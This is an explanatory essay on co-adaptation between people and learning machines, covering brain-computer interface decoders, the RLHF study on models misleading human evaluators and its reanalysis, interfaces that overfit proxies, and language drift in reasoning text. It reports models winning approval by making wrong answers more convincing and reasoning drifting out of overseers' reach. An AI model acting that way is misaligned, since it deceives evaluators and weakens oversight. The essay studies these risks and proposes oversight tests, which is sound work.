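The third machine took the lead because it learned over rules, which determined what each of the person's actions would achieve, and judged each rule by how well it served the machine's own goal after people had adjusted to it. Learning over rules wasn't enough by itself, since the second machine also did that and lost. Speed can't explain the results either, because the first machine updated 60 times a second and left the human in the lead, while the third changed its rule once every 40 seconds.

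A company that tests two versions of an AI assistant and keeps the one with higher approval is doing something similar. If overseers have had time to adjust to each version, the approval scores partly reflect that adjustment. The company could then select a version because it had made its overseers easier to satisfy, without anyone planning that. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens. It also favoured the machine in one respect, because participants had no reason to suspect that their response in one trial would shape the rule in the next. Someone who knew this might resist. Chasnov and colleagues note that a machine could then learn to anticipate the resistance, and that this could continue indefinitely, but they saw no such escalation.

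### Evaluators who approved more mistakes

The nearest AI counterpart is a model that developers train to win approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared small language models before and after RLHF. One model answered questions about long passages and gave an argument for each answer, and another wrote programs. The researchers could check each answer against a known correct one and each program against a full set of tests.

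Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. No one in either group knew whether an output came from before or after the training.

For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, a general one fitted to chatbot ratings and one fitted to judgements of this task. For programming, they had too few human ratings to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which was roughly how people in a pilot study had checked them.

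| Training | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved, so approval had risen mainly because $f$ had risen. The change was in the model, although Wen and colleagues conclude that RLHF weakened people's ability to evaluate. The evaluators hadn't taken part in the training, and nothing suggests that they became worse at judging other work. The study therefore shows only the model's half of a co-adaptive loop.

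These models dated from 2023 and had about seven billion parameters. A later reanalysis casts doubt on part of the result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the training code had cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's assessment, between 86 and 88 per cent of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the passages. A model trained under these conditions can't learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its reward only by making its answers more convincing.

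They then repeated the training for one of the three set-ups, which paired the questions with the general reward. They gave both models the full passage, used a newer language model and prompted it to reason before answering. This time accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent along with the reward.

When the critics shortened the passages again in their reanalysis but kept their other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer, but it doesn't fully explain why the original model got worse. The critics also didn't repeat the human study. They found milder problems in the programming task, where the code had cut off about 30 per cent of the problem descriptions, but said they would be "somewhat surprised" if those accounted for most of the effect. The programming result therefore looks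 the most secure of the three.

In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique that includes a reply, Wen's team defends the set-up as realistic. The team says that many companies shorten inputs, and that it withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model because real overseers don't have time to check long documents. The second point is reasonable in general but fits this study badly, because the study's evaluators had the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for.

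Chandna, Fluri and Carroll agree that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and they say that this has already happened in production systems trained on feedback from users. From their experiment, they add that approval can also rise because the work gets better, provided that the model can learn the task and the reward model has enough information to recognise a good answer. The risk that a model will mislead people is greatest on tasks that it can't yet do and the overseer can't check.

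### When the person's judgement moves

The researchers in the bar experiments fixed people's goal, but an overseer's standards can change. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked people whether the faces in a group looked more happy or more sad on average. The answers were slightly biased, and an algorithm trained on them became more biased than the people were. New participants then did the task while seeing the algorithm's answers. Over time their judgements shifted towards its bias, including those they made about a group before seeing the algorithm's answer for it.

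The algorithm shifted people's judgements because it was wrong in a consistent direction, even though it had no goal that conflicted with theirs. An accurate algorithm improved their judgements. The experiment didn't include a full feedback loop, since the algorithm learned from one group and influenced another. If developers retrained it on the second group's answers, the bias could grow, but how much would depend on the amount of new data and how strongly people resisted the algorithm's influence.

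Machine influence can also outlast contact with the machine. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* studied groups in which each generation of players learned from the one before. Some groups had machine players in their first generation. People in those groups made more moves that matched the machine's than people in all-human groups, and the difference remained four generations later, in the last generation. But they also earned more, so the influence was useful in this case.

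An overseer's growing agreement with a model doesn't show which kind of influence the model is having. To find out, a developer could test overseers on cases with independently known answers, before they start working with the model and again some months later, without showing them the model's answers.

### How far a better update rule can help

Designers of neural interfaces have never been able to assume that the machine's objective matches the user's. Madduri and colleagues point out that users weigh performance, effort and their own preferences in proportions that nobody knows exactly, so a decoder's objective will usually be a little off. But designers can reply that an interface meant to help someone is unlikely to work directly against them, and that they choose how it learns. The third machine in the bar experiments, for example, took over because its designers had programmed it to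 optimize its own objective.

The same laboratory has shown what a different choice can do. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025) built a machine that finds the human's ideal point without knowing the human's cost. The participants tried to keep a circle small, and its radius showed the cost

$$c(h,m)=\tfrac12h^2+\tfrac12m^2$$

The cost is lowest when both actions are zero, but the machine observed only the actions. Suppose it correctly estimates the person's best action as 0 but estimates its own as 0.4. It then follows the rule $m=h+0.4$ for ten seconds, so the person can raise or lower the machine's action by changing their own. The person does best at $h=-0.2$, which brings the machine's action to 0.2. The machine takes 0.2 as its new estimate and repeats the process, so in theory the error halves every round.

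Eighty people played the simplest version, ten from each of eight starting points, and 20 more played each of three versions in which one or both sides controlled two numbers. In all four versions, the machine's guesses consistently converged on the human's ideal within ten rounds. Like the machine that took over in the earlier game, this one learned by varying its rule and measuring how people responded, but it used what it learned to follow them. The choice of objective therefore matters at least as much as whether a machine learns over actions or rules.

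Designers can also have the machine estimate the user's objective while it helps. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* describes a robot that did this for 20 people performing wrist movements. For a representative participant, the estimate settled in about 20 seconds.

Both methods depend on people responding to their real costs. The experimenters guaranteed this in the circle game by choosing the cost and displaying it continuously. Someone wearing a robotic brace can feel when it makes them work harder. An overseer who approves faulty payroll code feels nothing at the time, and may never learn that some staff got the wrong pay. A machine that followed this overseer's responses would converge on code that looks right in a ten-minute review.

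A developer's freedom to choose the update rule helps most where overseers can recognise a bad result. Otherwise, the developer first has to improve the judgements that the rule relies on. Wen and colleagues say that verdicts from experts with unlimited time are too expensive for large-scale training, but a developer could still pay for them on a small random sample of outputs and compare them with the ordinary ratings. If the ordinary ratings keep rising while the experts find no improvement, the system has started to serve a different goal from the overseer's.

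## When the pair settles and when it does not

A pair can fail to settle even when the human and machine have the same goal and both can detect every error. If both correct the same error, their combined correction may be too large, as in the earlier example of the cursor that was 20 degrees off. An illustrative model with one number for each learner is enough to calculate how much correction is too much, though real people and decoders are more complex.

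### A model with two numbers

A user wants to move a cursor one unit to the right. The encoder $e$ is the strength of the signal the user sends, and the decoder $d$ is the number by which the machine multiplies it. The cursor moves a distance $de$, so the error is

$$r = 1-de$$

After each attempt, both sides step in the direction that reduces $r^2/2$, the human at rate $a$ and the machine at rate $b$:

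$$e_{\text{new}} = e + a\,r\,d \qquad d_{\text{new}} = d + b\,r\,e$$

Multiplying the two new values together gives the next error:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r\left[1-(ad^2+be^2)-ab\,r\,de\right]$$

Near a solution $r$ is small, so the last term hardly matters. Each round then multiplies the error by about

$$1-(ad^2+be^2)$$

The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so the sum $ad^2+be^2$ must lie between 0 and 2. If the factor is negative, the cursor overshoots and the error changes sign. The table gives the factor near $e=d=1$ for a human whose rate is 0.5.

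| Machine's rate $b$ | Only the machine adapts | Both adapt at once | They take turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1.2 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| 1.8 | −0.8 | −1.3 | −0.4 |

When both rates are 0.5, each side removes half the error and none is left after one round. If the machine's rate is 1.2 instead, an error of 0.1 becomes −0.07, then 0.05, and keeps shrinking. At 1.8, it becomes −0.13, then 0.17, and keeps growing. Yet either learner would settle alone, since each round the human would multiply the error by 0.5 and the machine would multiply it by −0.8. An engineer who tested this decoder on a simulated user who never learns would see the error shrink and have no warning that it would grow with a user who does learn.

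The last column shows why turn-taking helps. If the machine waits for the human's correction and responds only to the remaining error, the two factors multiply instead of the two corrections adding up. Two learners who are each stable alone then stay stable together. With modest rates, though, turn-taking is slower, leaving a quarter of the error where simultaneous correction would have left none.

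### Many ways to be right

The pair $e=d=1$ is only one solution. A strong signal with an insensitive decoder ($e=2$, $d=0.5$) works just as well, and so does any other pair whose product is 1. Which one the learners reach depends on where they start and how fast each adapts. For very small steps, a short calculation shows that one quantity never changes:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(be^2-ad^2\right)=2be(a\,r\,d)-2ad(b\,r\,e)=0$$

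Suppose $e$ and $d$ both start at 0.5. With equal learning rates, $e^2-d^2$ stays at zero, so both end at 1. If the machine learns four times as fast as the user, $4e^2-d^2$ stays at 0.75, and the pair ends near $e=0.78$ and $d=1.29$. The cursor lands on the target in both cases, but the user in the second case has learned less and sends a signal 22 per cent weaker. The faster learner removes the error before the slower one has time to learn from it. Albert (2022) considers the same effect between two learning systems inside one person, where progress by either reduces the error that drives the other.

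So accurate control doesn't show how much the human has learned or whether the pair's solution would still work with a different partner.

Because there are many solutions, the unstable pair in the table can still settle. Starting at $e=1$ and $d=0.9$, with rates of 0.5 and 1.8, it swings away from (1, 1) until the error reaches 0.43 after six rounds. The swings then begin to shrink because the pair has drifted towards another solution, near $e=0.81$ and $d=1.23$, where the sum $ad^2+be^2$ is 1.95, just inside the limit. This is possible only if the product of the two rates is below 1, because the sum can't fall below $2\sqrt{ab}$ at any solution. A real user might have given up during those six rounds.

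### When effort has a cost

In the two-number model nobody minds how strong the signal is. The game-theoretic model that the Washington team published in 2021, which Madduri sets out in full in her thesis, adds a cost for effort on each side. With one signal channel and a target one unit away, the costs are

$$c_E=(1-de)^2+\lambda e^2 \qquad c_D=(1-de)^2+\lambda d^2$$

The penalty $\lambda$ reduces the infinitely many solutions to two, $e=d=\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ and the same pair with both signs reversed. It also makes the cursor stop short of the target, because $de$ is now $1-\lambda$ instead of 1. If $\lambda$ reaches 1, the only resting point left is $e=d=0$, where the user sends nothing and the decoder outputs nothing.

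For $\lambda=\tfrac12$, Madduri finds that the distance from the resting point shrinks by the factors

$$1-2\alpha_E \qquad 1-2\alpha_D$$

where $\alpha_E$ and $\alpha_D$ are the two adaptation rates. The pair converges whenever each rate is between 0 and 1, and it does so fastest when both are 0.5. This seems to contradict the two-number model, because the rates no longer add up and neither learner has to allow for the other.

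The separation depends on the choice of $\lambda$. How much each learner's slope changes when the other moves is given by the mixed second derivative of the shared error and effort costs, which at the resting point is

$$2-4\lambda$$

That is zero only at $\lambda=\tfrac12$, where the cursor covers half the distance to the target. With $\lambda=0.1$ it covers nine tenths, but two equal rates must then stay below about 0.56 instead of 1. With no penalty, the rates add again and their sum must be below 1, which is the same limit as in the two-number model after accounting for that model's factor of a half. An engineer who wants accurate control therefore shouldn't use Madduri's result to justify setting the decoder's rate without regard to the user's. Her more general conclusion, that a decoder may never settle if it learns too fast and delays convergence if it learns too slowly, doesn't depend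 on the special case.

With more channels, there are again many solutions. The encoder and decoder are then vectors that must align, but any shared direction works equally well. In a simulation with ten channels and $\lambda=0.25$, Madduri's pair brought the cursor to three quarters of the target distance, as the formula predicts.

### Do people learn like this?

Neither learner knows the other's numbers, so neither can follow the slope of its own cost exactly. In Madduri's simulations, each learner instead tried small random changes and observed how they affected its own cost. The pair still converged over 100 runs.

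Random trial and error is probably too slow to be a good model of how the human learns. Kim, Mostafa and Tweed (2017) had 12 people practise shooting at targets in 30 blocks of 15 shots, with the first six blocks as a warm-up. The participants improved faster than random search could explain. This supports the simpler assumption that people use the direction of an error to correct it, at least when they can see which way they missed.

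*Human-Machine Co-Learning*, van Zoelen's thesis about people and machines working as a team, poses a more serious problem for all these models. It concludes that stable strategies emerge and then one side suddenly adapts, rather than behaviour changing gradually. Someone who switches strategy abruptly, as some of the Washington volunteers may have done, has no single adaptation rate, and the switch may put the pair close to a quite different solution. The models are then useful for describing what happens between switches, but of little use for predicting when a switch will happen.

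### Learners who have to guess about each other

The 2013 model by Merel and colleagues is closer to a working BCI. A simulated user follows a target through three-dimensional space, sending signals that depend on the target's position and on where the decoder last put the cursor. The decoder is a Kalman filter. Like Madduri's model, this one penalizes strong signals. Without the penalty, the solutions diverge, because the user can always overcome the noise by sending stronger signals.

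The researchers first gave each side perfect knowledge of the other and let them take turns. The error fell quickly and then levelled off, and the encoder's numbers settled too. But pairs that started with different random encoders levelled off at somewhat different errors. In the two-number model every solution is equally accurate, whereas here a pair can get stuck with a poor one. Merel and colleagues suggest that an engineer might improve the outcome by choosing decoder updates that steer the pair to a different solution.

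Each side then had to estimate the other from what it could observe, giving less weight to older observations. The pair still improved, and generally improved more when the decoder looked one step ahead. To do this, the decoder fitted itself to the current user, predicted how that user would respond to the new decoder, and fitted itself again to the prediction. Looking two or more steps ahead was no better than looking one step ahead, and was sometimes worse than not looking ahead at all, presumably because the decoder was basing predictions on its own earlier mistakes.

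A decoder that looked ahead helped most when simulated users were unsure about the decoder and tolerated large changes in it. A user who expects the decoder to stay the same adapts slowly to a new one, so a decoder that anticipates the user's response changes too soon. Merel and colleagues point out that real users will learn less efficiently than their simulated user. They think this leaves more room for a decoder to help, but it also makes the user's next step harder to predict.

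### How fast should the machine learn?

*A mathematical model for the two-learners problem* (Müller, Vidaurre and colleagues, 2017) examines when the pair settles, using both simulated and real users. Its model links a linear human learner and a linear machine learner through a shared measure of loss. In simulation, the pair easily stalled or got out of sync at some settings. Between these extremes, the machine learned at an intermediate rate and the pair converged quickly across a broad range of such rates, largely regardless of the human's characteristics. When people controlled a cursor under a distortion while the machine adapted to them, intermediate rates again gave the best performance and the best behavioural ratings.

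The two-number model behaves in much the same way, with one range of machine rates suiting very different people. Near (1, 1), a machine rate of 0.7 gives a factor of 0.2 with a slow human ($a=0.1$) and −0.6 with a fast one ($a=0.9$), so both pairs settle. At a rate of 1.5, the factors are −0.6 and −1.4, and only the pair with the slow human settles.

The model can also stall. If $e$ and $d$ are both close to zero, changes by either side barely affect the cursor, so neither side learns much. With both numbers at 0.05 and both rates at 0.1, ten rounds reduce the error only from 0.998 to about 0.98. A user whose early signals produce almost no movement may conclude that the device is broken.

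Noise is another reason to avoid high rates, even ones at which the pair would settle. Suppose the machine misreads the error by a random amount each round. The typical error that remains, as a multiple of the typical misreading, is

$$\frac{b}{\sqrt{1-(1-a-b)^2}}$$

For a human rate of 0.5, this is 0.11 when the machine's rate is 0.1, 0.5 when it is 0.5, and 1.7 when it is 1.2. The pair with the machine rate of 1.2 is stable by the earlier test, but it never settles because the machine keeps adjusting to its own misreadings.

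*Model and experiments to optimize co-adaptation in a simplified myoelectric control system* found this trade-off in a task controlled by muscle signals. The researchers rotated the direction in which each muscle pulled the cursor, because how people adapt to this disturbance is well understood. In simulations, a fairly low adaptation rate for the machine minimised the final error but made adaptation slow and incomplete, while higher rates sped it up but amplified noise. After checking this on people, the researchers tested a variable rate that combined the advantages of low and high rates. They also let the rate differ between directions of movement, so that the machine could adapt only in the directions that needed it.

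De Santis simulated every combination of 20 human and 20 machine learning rates, 20 times each. Her interface has no target, so she measured the angle between the plane in which the user mostly moved and the plane to which the interface responded. When the two rates were similar, the angle ended below one degree on average. Across all combinations it averaged 11.5 degrees, and with a fixed interface it stayed above 40 degrees. The worst pairs combined a fast interface with a very slow user, or a slow interface with a very fast user. She recommends choosing an interface that is too slow over one that is too fast, because a slow interface delays convergence or produces a poorer fit, while one that is too fast makes the joint solution unstable.

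De Santis takes this as evidence that co-adaptation beats learning by the user alone. The evidence is weaker than the angles suggest, because an interface that turns towards whatever the user is already doing will reduce the angle even if this doesn't help the user do anything more useful. She also notes that her result on matched rates seems to conflict with an experiment by Igual and colleagues, in which unequal rates made a muscle-controlled interface more likely to settle. The two-number model can't resolve this, because at (1, 1) only the sum of the rates matters, so matching them brings no benefit in itself.

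No single best rate carries over from one system to another. De Santis recommends a rate of about 0.001, applied to every sample. At 50 samples a second, this would replace 63 per cent of the old estimate in 20 seconds. That is closer to the fast decoder in the Washington muscle experiment than to the slow one, even though the slow decoder's rate was a much larger number, 0.25.

These models also often assume that users are always motivated to attempt the task, a problem Madduri and colleagues warn about in their review. The review cites evidence that the frequency of decoder updates affects people's engagement during their first calibration. A bored user corrects less, which lowers the human rate just when the machine may depend on those corrections.

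### Updates that arrive late and all at once

An AI developer usually trains a new model on judgements of an old one. In the two-number model, this means that the machine responds to an earlier error while the human responds to the present one. With a delay of one round, the error near (1, 1) follows

$$r_{t+1}=(1-a)r_t-b\,r_{t-1}$$

When the human's rate is 0.5, the delay lowers the limit that the machine's rate must stay below from 1.5 to 1. At a machine rate of 1.2, swings that would die away without the delay instead grow by about a tenth each round.

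Large models mostly change in jumps, with long gaps between them. A gap should help for the same reason turn-taking does, but only if the developer measures the error at the end of the gap. Suppose an assistant's answers run 80 words too long. Its overseers start asking for shorter ones and halve the excess each week, so after three weeks the answers are only ten words too long. The developer then releases a model trained on ratings from before those three weeks, and it cuts 80 words. The overseers still ask for brevity out of habit, so the answers are now 70 words too short.

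With ratings from the third week, the developer would have cut ten words and the answers would have been the right length. The pair would then have settled, but in a way that depended on the overseers' workaround of asking for brevity, and newcomers who didn't know to ask for it would get answers 70 words too long. A better approach would be to store each rating with the request that produced the answer. The developer could then tell how long the answers are when nobody asks for brevity, correct that length, and announce that the special request is no longer necessary.

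Whether there is a loop depends on whose judgements the machine learns from. A single overseer has little effect on a model with millions of users, so their corrections won't set off growing swings, even if a new release fits their habits badly. Models of co-adaptation apply better to an assistant that stores one person's corrections, or to a small team of raters whose judgements train the next version. They can also apply to a large population if most people learn the same workaround at about the same time, because the average rating then shifts as a single learner's would.

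The numbers don't carry over, because nobody has measured an overseer's adaptation rate in units that a developer could compare with the size of a model update. The models also assume that both sides see the same error, but an overseer who misses a fault has no error to respond to, so the pair can become steady while the fault remains. Even when both learners settle, the equilibrium may favour the machine, as Chasnov and colleagues showed in their bar experiment.

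### Seven works out of fifty

Research on human-AI collaboration could in principle have filled these gaps. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, reviewed 50 works on systems that adapt to people or affect how people adapt to them, and recorded who changed in each:

| Who adapts | Works |
|---|---|
| Nobody, because the design covers a single interaction | 23 |
| Only the human | 12 |
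| Only the AI | 8 |
| Both | 7 |

Only 11 of the 50 followed people beyond one episode. The seven mutual cases also can't be pooled to find a safe rate of adaptation, because they are too varied. They include a catalogue of patterns in human-robot learning, a system that mediates between people with different opinions, and a theory about whole populations.

Moghaddam and Alipour stopped searching once new works no longer added categories to their scheme. They don't claim to have found every relevant study, so seven in 50 isn't an estimate for the whole field. But they searched specifically for work on adaptation, and 33 of the 50 works appeared from 2023 onwards. If experiments that follow two learners over many updates were common, their search should have found more of them.

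They also found that researchers rarely specify how anyone would check an update before it takes effect or withdraw it afterwards. Omitting a way to withdraw updates is serious for a pair that may not settle, because a developer who sees growing swings needs a previous version to go back to. Going back is another abrupt change for the overseers.

Moghaddam and Alipour say that a proper test of the loop would need the same partners to meet repeatedly. Researchers would compare the pair in every episode with the better of the human and the AI working alone, because a pair can settle at a level below what one partner could do without the other. They cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that human-AI combinations do worse on average than the better of the two alone. Researchers would also need to track throughout the study how well people judge when to rely on the AI.

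### An experiment with overseers

An experiment could have programmers review code written by an AI assistant. The researchers would plant faults in some of the code so that they knew what the reviewers should catch. The assistant would learn from the reviewers' corrections over at least ten updates, since two or three are too few to tell a swing from chance variation.

The researchers would randomly assign reviewers to assistants whose updates were small or large, came every day or every two weeks, and used a little feedback or a lot. Another group would work with an assistant that never changed. The Washington experiment varied only the size of its updates, so it couldn't separate the effect of noise from the effect of people failing to keep up. The researchers could pool corrections from several reviewers in some groups to vary the amount of feedback without also varying the time between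 updates.

Developers could make a small update to a language model by averaging its old weights with the retrained ones. The model's behaviour might not change in proportion to its weights, so they would have to measure how much it changes with each update on a fixed set of programming tasks.

To measure the reviewers' progress separately from the assistant's, developers would mix a fixed set of old code into the reviewers' work and test the assistant's code independently. They would also make small random changes to the assistant's behaviour, like the probes Waggoner proposes for decoders, to see how quickly the reviewers responded. They could use the results to estimate the human adaptation rate that the models assume.

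The researchers would not need a huge number of reviewers. To distinguish a group that catches 80 per cent of planted faults from one that catches 70 per cent, they would need about 300 independent judgements from each group. Since each reviewer would make many judgements, these would not be fully independent, so a safer target is 600 per group, or 30 reviewers with 20 planted faults each.

If the two learners are overcorrecting, the errors of both reviewers and assistant should switch direction from one update to the next, especially when updates are large and use old feedback. In that case, longer gaps between updates should help even if the amount of feedback stays the same. If noise is the main problem, more feedback should help even if the gaps stay short. If, regardless of the size and timing of updates, the groups with learning assistants catch as many faults as the group whose assistant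 never changes, the pace of updates matters little for this kind of oversight, and developers can choose release dates on other grounds.

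## When a pair develops conventions of its own

When two learners settle on a solution, it works for them but may not work for anyone else. In the two-number model, where the decoder multiplies the user's signal strength $e$ by $d$, one pair ended at (1, 1) and another, with a faster-learning decoder, near (0.78, 1.29). Both put the cursor exactly on the target, one unit away. The table shows what happens if the pairs swap partners.

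| User | Decoder | Distance moved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ($e=1$) | First ($d=1$) | 1.00 | On target |
| Second ($e=0.78$) | Second ($d=1.29$) | 1.00 | On target |
| First ($e=1$) | Second ($d=1.29$) | 1.29 | Overshoots by 29 per cent |
| Second ($e=0.78$) | First ($d=1$) | 0.78 | Undershoots by 22 per cent |

Each user would probably conclude that the new decoder was faulty, though it had worked perfectly for someone else. At moderate learning rates, the new pairs would remove these errors within a few rounds.

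Other swaps are worse. In the version of the model with a penalty for effort, one pair can settle with both numbers positive and another with both negative. Each pair moves the cursor towards the target, but if the pairs swap partners, the cursor moves just as far in the opposite direction. With ten signal channels, two pairs can settle on signals at right angles to each other, and a user who switches to the other pair's decoder can't move the cursor at all. Pairs have more room to develop a private protocol when a task has many equally good solutions.

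### An interface learned without a task

Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, asked how a machine could learn to interpret someone's commands without being told what the person was trying to do. Their software scores an interface by its mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another:

$$I=H(x)-H(x\mid s,s')$$

Here $x$ is the user's command, and $s$ and $s'$ are the situations before and after it. $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. The score is high when the user gives varied commands and an observer could tell from each result which command produced it.

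Suppose someone pushes a mouse up, down, left and right equally often, so that $H(x)$ is 2 bits. If each of the four pushes moves the cursor in a different direction, the movement identifies the push and the score is 2. If left and right pushes both move the cursor to the right, the score falls to 1.5. A mouse that reverses every direction scores 2, like an ordinary one, because the formula doesn't account for what a command ought to mean. Reddy and colleagues rely on the user for that, assuming that people give noisier commands through an interface they find unintuitive.

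In the main study, 12 people steered a cursor from the centre of the screen to a target, using a mouse whose directions the software had rotated by a random angle. After ten attempts the software calculated the score, without using the target's position, and a statistical model fitted to all the scores so far picked the next angle. The software tried at most 30 angles, which took less than half an hour. By the end people were moving in nearly straight lines and did far better than with random angles. The score tracked their actual performance closely, with a rank correlation of 0.87. In recordings from earlier studies of typing, games and simulated robots, the average correlation was 0.43.

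The final angles clustered around 0 and 180 degrees, so some people ended up with an ordinary mouse and others with a reversed one. If two people from different groups swapped interfaces, both would at first send the cursor directly away from the target. This is a prediction from the geometry, since the study measured people only with their own interfaces.

Another user, the study's first author, used hand gestures to play a game about landing a spacecraft. The interface used eight adjustable numbers to turn the distances between his thumb and fingertips into engine commands. After 200 attempts he could usually avoid crashing and sometimes landed. Touching index finger to thumb fired the right thruster, while touching ring finger to thumb fired the left thruster and the main engine together. No gesture fired the left thruster alone, so he alternated between the two gestures to come down level.

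The result depended on where the random search began, which hand positions he found comfortable and how he worked around the missing command. A newcomer would have to discover all of this by experiment. Ordinary users might fare very differently from a single expert who helped design the method, but the case shows how a convention can form without anyone choosing it.

### Fewer neurons carry the control

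Co-adaptation can also change which neurons a brain relies on. Madduri and colleagues cite the monkeys that steered with about 18 neurons as evidence that users need fewer neurons when the decoder adapts alongside them. In *Sensorimotor Perturbations to Study Neural Computations of Motor Learning*, Rajeswaran (2026) examined how this change develops over days of practice, using ten series of recordings from Orsborn's two monkeys.

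For each series, Rajeswaran tested how well the neurons that drove the cursor predicted which of eight targets the monkey was aiming for. She added neurons one at a time, starting with the most informative, and counted how many it took to reach 80 per cent of the best accuracy. This number fell between early and late practice in all ten series. In two series with a fixed decoder, from Ganguly and Carmena's monkeys, it stayed the same or rose.

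Two series are too few for a strong comparison, so Rajeswaran also trained identical copies of an artificial network with fixed and adaptive decoders. Each copy had 100 units, 12 of which drove a cursor. The results suggested that the adaptive decoder itself helps to concentrate the information. The proposed reason is that a decoder that removes errors also changes the feedback a brain uses to work out which neurons need to change.

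A small set of neurons isn't in itself a private protocol. To show that one had formed, researchers would have to give the monkeys another decoder and compare their loss of performance with that of monkeys trained on a fixed decoder. But concentrating control in a few neurons does make it more vulnerable, because the others can't easily compensate if those few drop out of the recording or a new decoder gives them little weight.

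The user may also hardly change. *De Novo Brain-Computer Interfacing Deforms Manifold of Populational Neural Activity Patterns* reports that people's scalp recordings changed to suit a fixed decoder, but did not change to suit a decoder that the software constantly refitted to their current activity. Much the same happens in the two-number model when the machine learns far faster than the user. Almost everything specific to the pair is then in the decoder, so a person who loses that decoder has learned little that would help with the next one.

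### A better score and a worse result

A pair's conventions can also stop serving the user. Many newer BCIs add an AI layer that completes sentences, smooths movements or adjusts therapy, and this layer may keep learning from the user's reactions. Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, uses the term "neuroadaptive overfitting" for what happens if the layer increasingly optimises a short-term proxy at the expense of the user's lasting goals. For an assistance policy $a$ that changes with use, the condition is

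$$\Delta P_{\text{proximal}}(a)>0 \quad\text{while}\quad \Delta G_{\text{durable}}(a)<0$$

$P$ is the proxy, such as how readily the user accepts suggestions. $G$ is a lasting goal that the researchers specified in advance, such as saying what the user means.

A hypothetical woman uses a speech BCI that suggests whole sentences. In March she accepts 60 per cent of the suggestions, and she later tells a researcher that 95 per cent of the sentences spoken for her were what she meant. The system learns from her choices and increasingly suggests short, common phrases. By June she accepts 85 per cent of the suggestions and talks faster, but says that only 80 per cent of the sentences were what she meant. When she starts to say that she is worried about an operation, the system suggests "I'm fine, thanks", and she is too tired to correct it. Her family hears fluent speech and has no reason to suspect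 a problem.

If the system had pushed the same phrases from the first day without learning, Nagarajan would call that over-assistance, because overfitting requires a policy that changes in response to the user. Decoding errors aren't overfitting either, and Nagarajan suggests ruling them out by replaying the same decoded signals through different kinds of assistance. The proposed remedy is to help quickly when the user's intention is clear and little is at stake, and to ask for confirmation when the intention is unclear or a mistake would be serious.

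This proposal includes no new data, so how often the problem occurs is unknown. The condition also needs care, because researchers who specify ten lasting goals will quite likely see one decline by chance, and a user may knowingly give up some precision for speed, as Nagarajan accepts. Still, the condition requires researchers to write down what the assistance is for before they look at the scores, which would be a good habit for AI developers too.

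### Programs that lost their English

Concern about private languages in AI predates today's chatbots. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) describes an experiment with two translation programs. One turned French into English, the other turned that English into German, and the training rewarded them only for the German. The researchers scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The programs got better at working together, raising the German score from 16.3 to 24.5, but the language they shared drifted away from English, and the English score fell from 27.2 to 12.4.

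Most of the improvement didn't depend on this drift. When the researchers froze the French-to-English program and trained only its partner, the German score still rose to 22.4, about three quarters of the full gain. In another test, they rewarded the French-to-English program for producing plausible English and for matching a picture of the scene. The German score rose to about 28, higher than without these rewards, and the English score recovered to between 24 and 26.

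The picture matters because fluent text can hide a private meaning. In an example from Lee and colleagues, programs rewarded only for good English could settle on "democracy is a political system" as the message for two elephants and a lion, and an outsider reading that sentence would not know what it meant.

*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) presents a remedy for language drift that needs no separate test of grammar or meaning. The method periodically copies a program, trains the copy on the task, and then has the original imitate the copy's output. This reduced drift and improved task performance in both a simple signalling game and a translation game.

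### Is reasoning text getting harder to read?

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can check this text for signs of trouble. But developers often train such models with reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer, so nothing in that training keeps the reasoning in ordinary English.

In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) trained three small models, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. They trained each model five times by reinforcement learning and five times by imitating written solutions. Other small models then saw part of a trained model's reasoning, without the question, and had to guess which answer it had given. For Llama and Gemma, their guesses were less accurate when the reasoning came from the reinforcement-trained versions, even when the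 versions compared were matched for accuracy. For Qwen there was almost no difference. Before training, Qwen already produced the right answer about 61 per cent of the time and mostly had to learn to stop writing afterwards. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift comes from learning tasks that are new to the model.

They also ran something close to a partner swap, in which the readers were the other four versions of the same model, trained the same way on the same problems. The reinforcement-trained versions of Llama and Gemma understood one another less well than the imitation-trained versions did, which suggests each had drifted in its own direction. But the imitation-trained versions had all copied the same written solutions, so they were bound to share a style. The reinforcement-trained versions were also weak, averaging 23 per cent accuracy for Llama and 12 per cent for Gemma.

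Sullivan and Koller go further and prove that any limit on language drift also limits the reward a model can earn. The proof depends on a very broad definition of drift, which covers answers as well as reasoning. Suppose people get a question right 90 per cent of the time, and a model gets it right 99.9 per cent of the time while reasoning in clear, ordinary English. On this definition it has drifted by at least

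$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.999}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.001}\approx0.37$$

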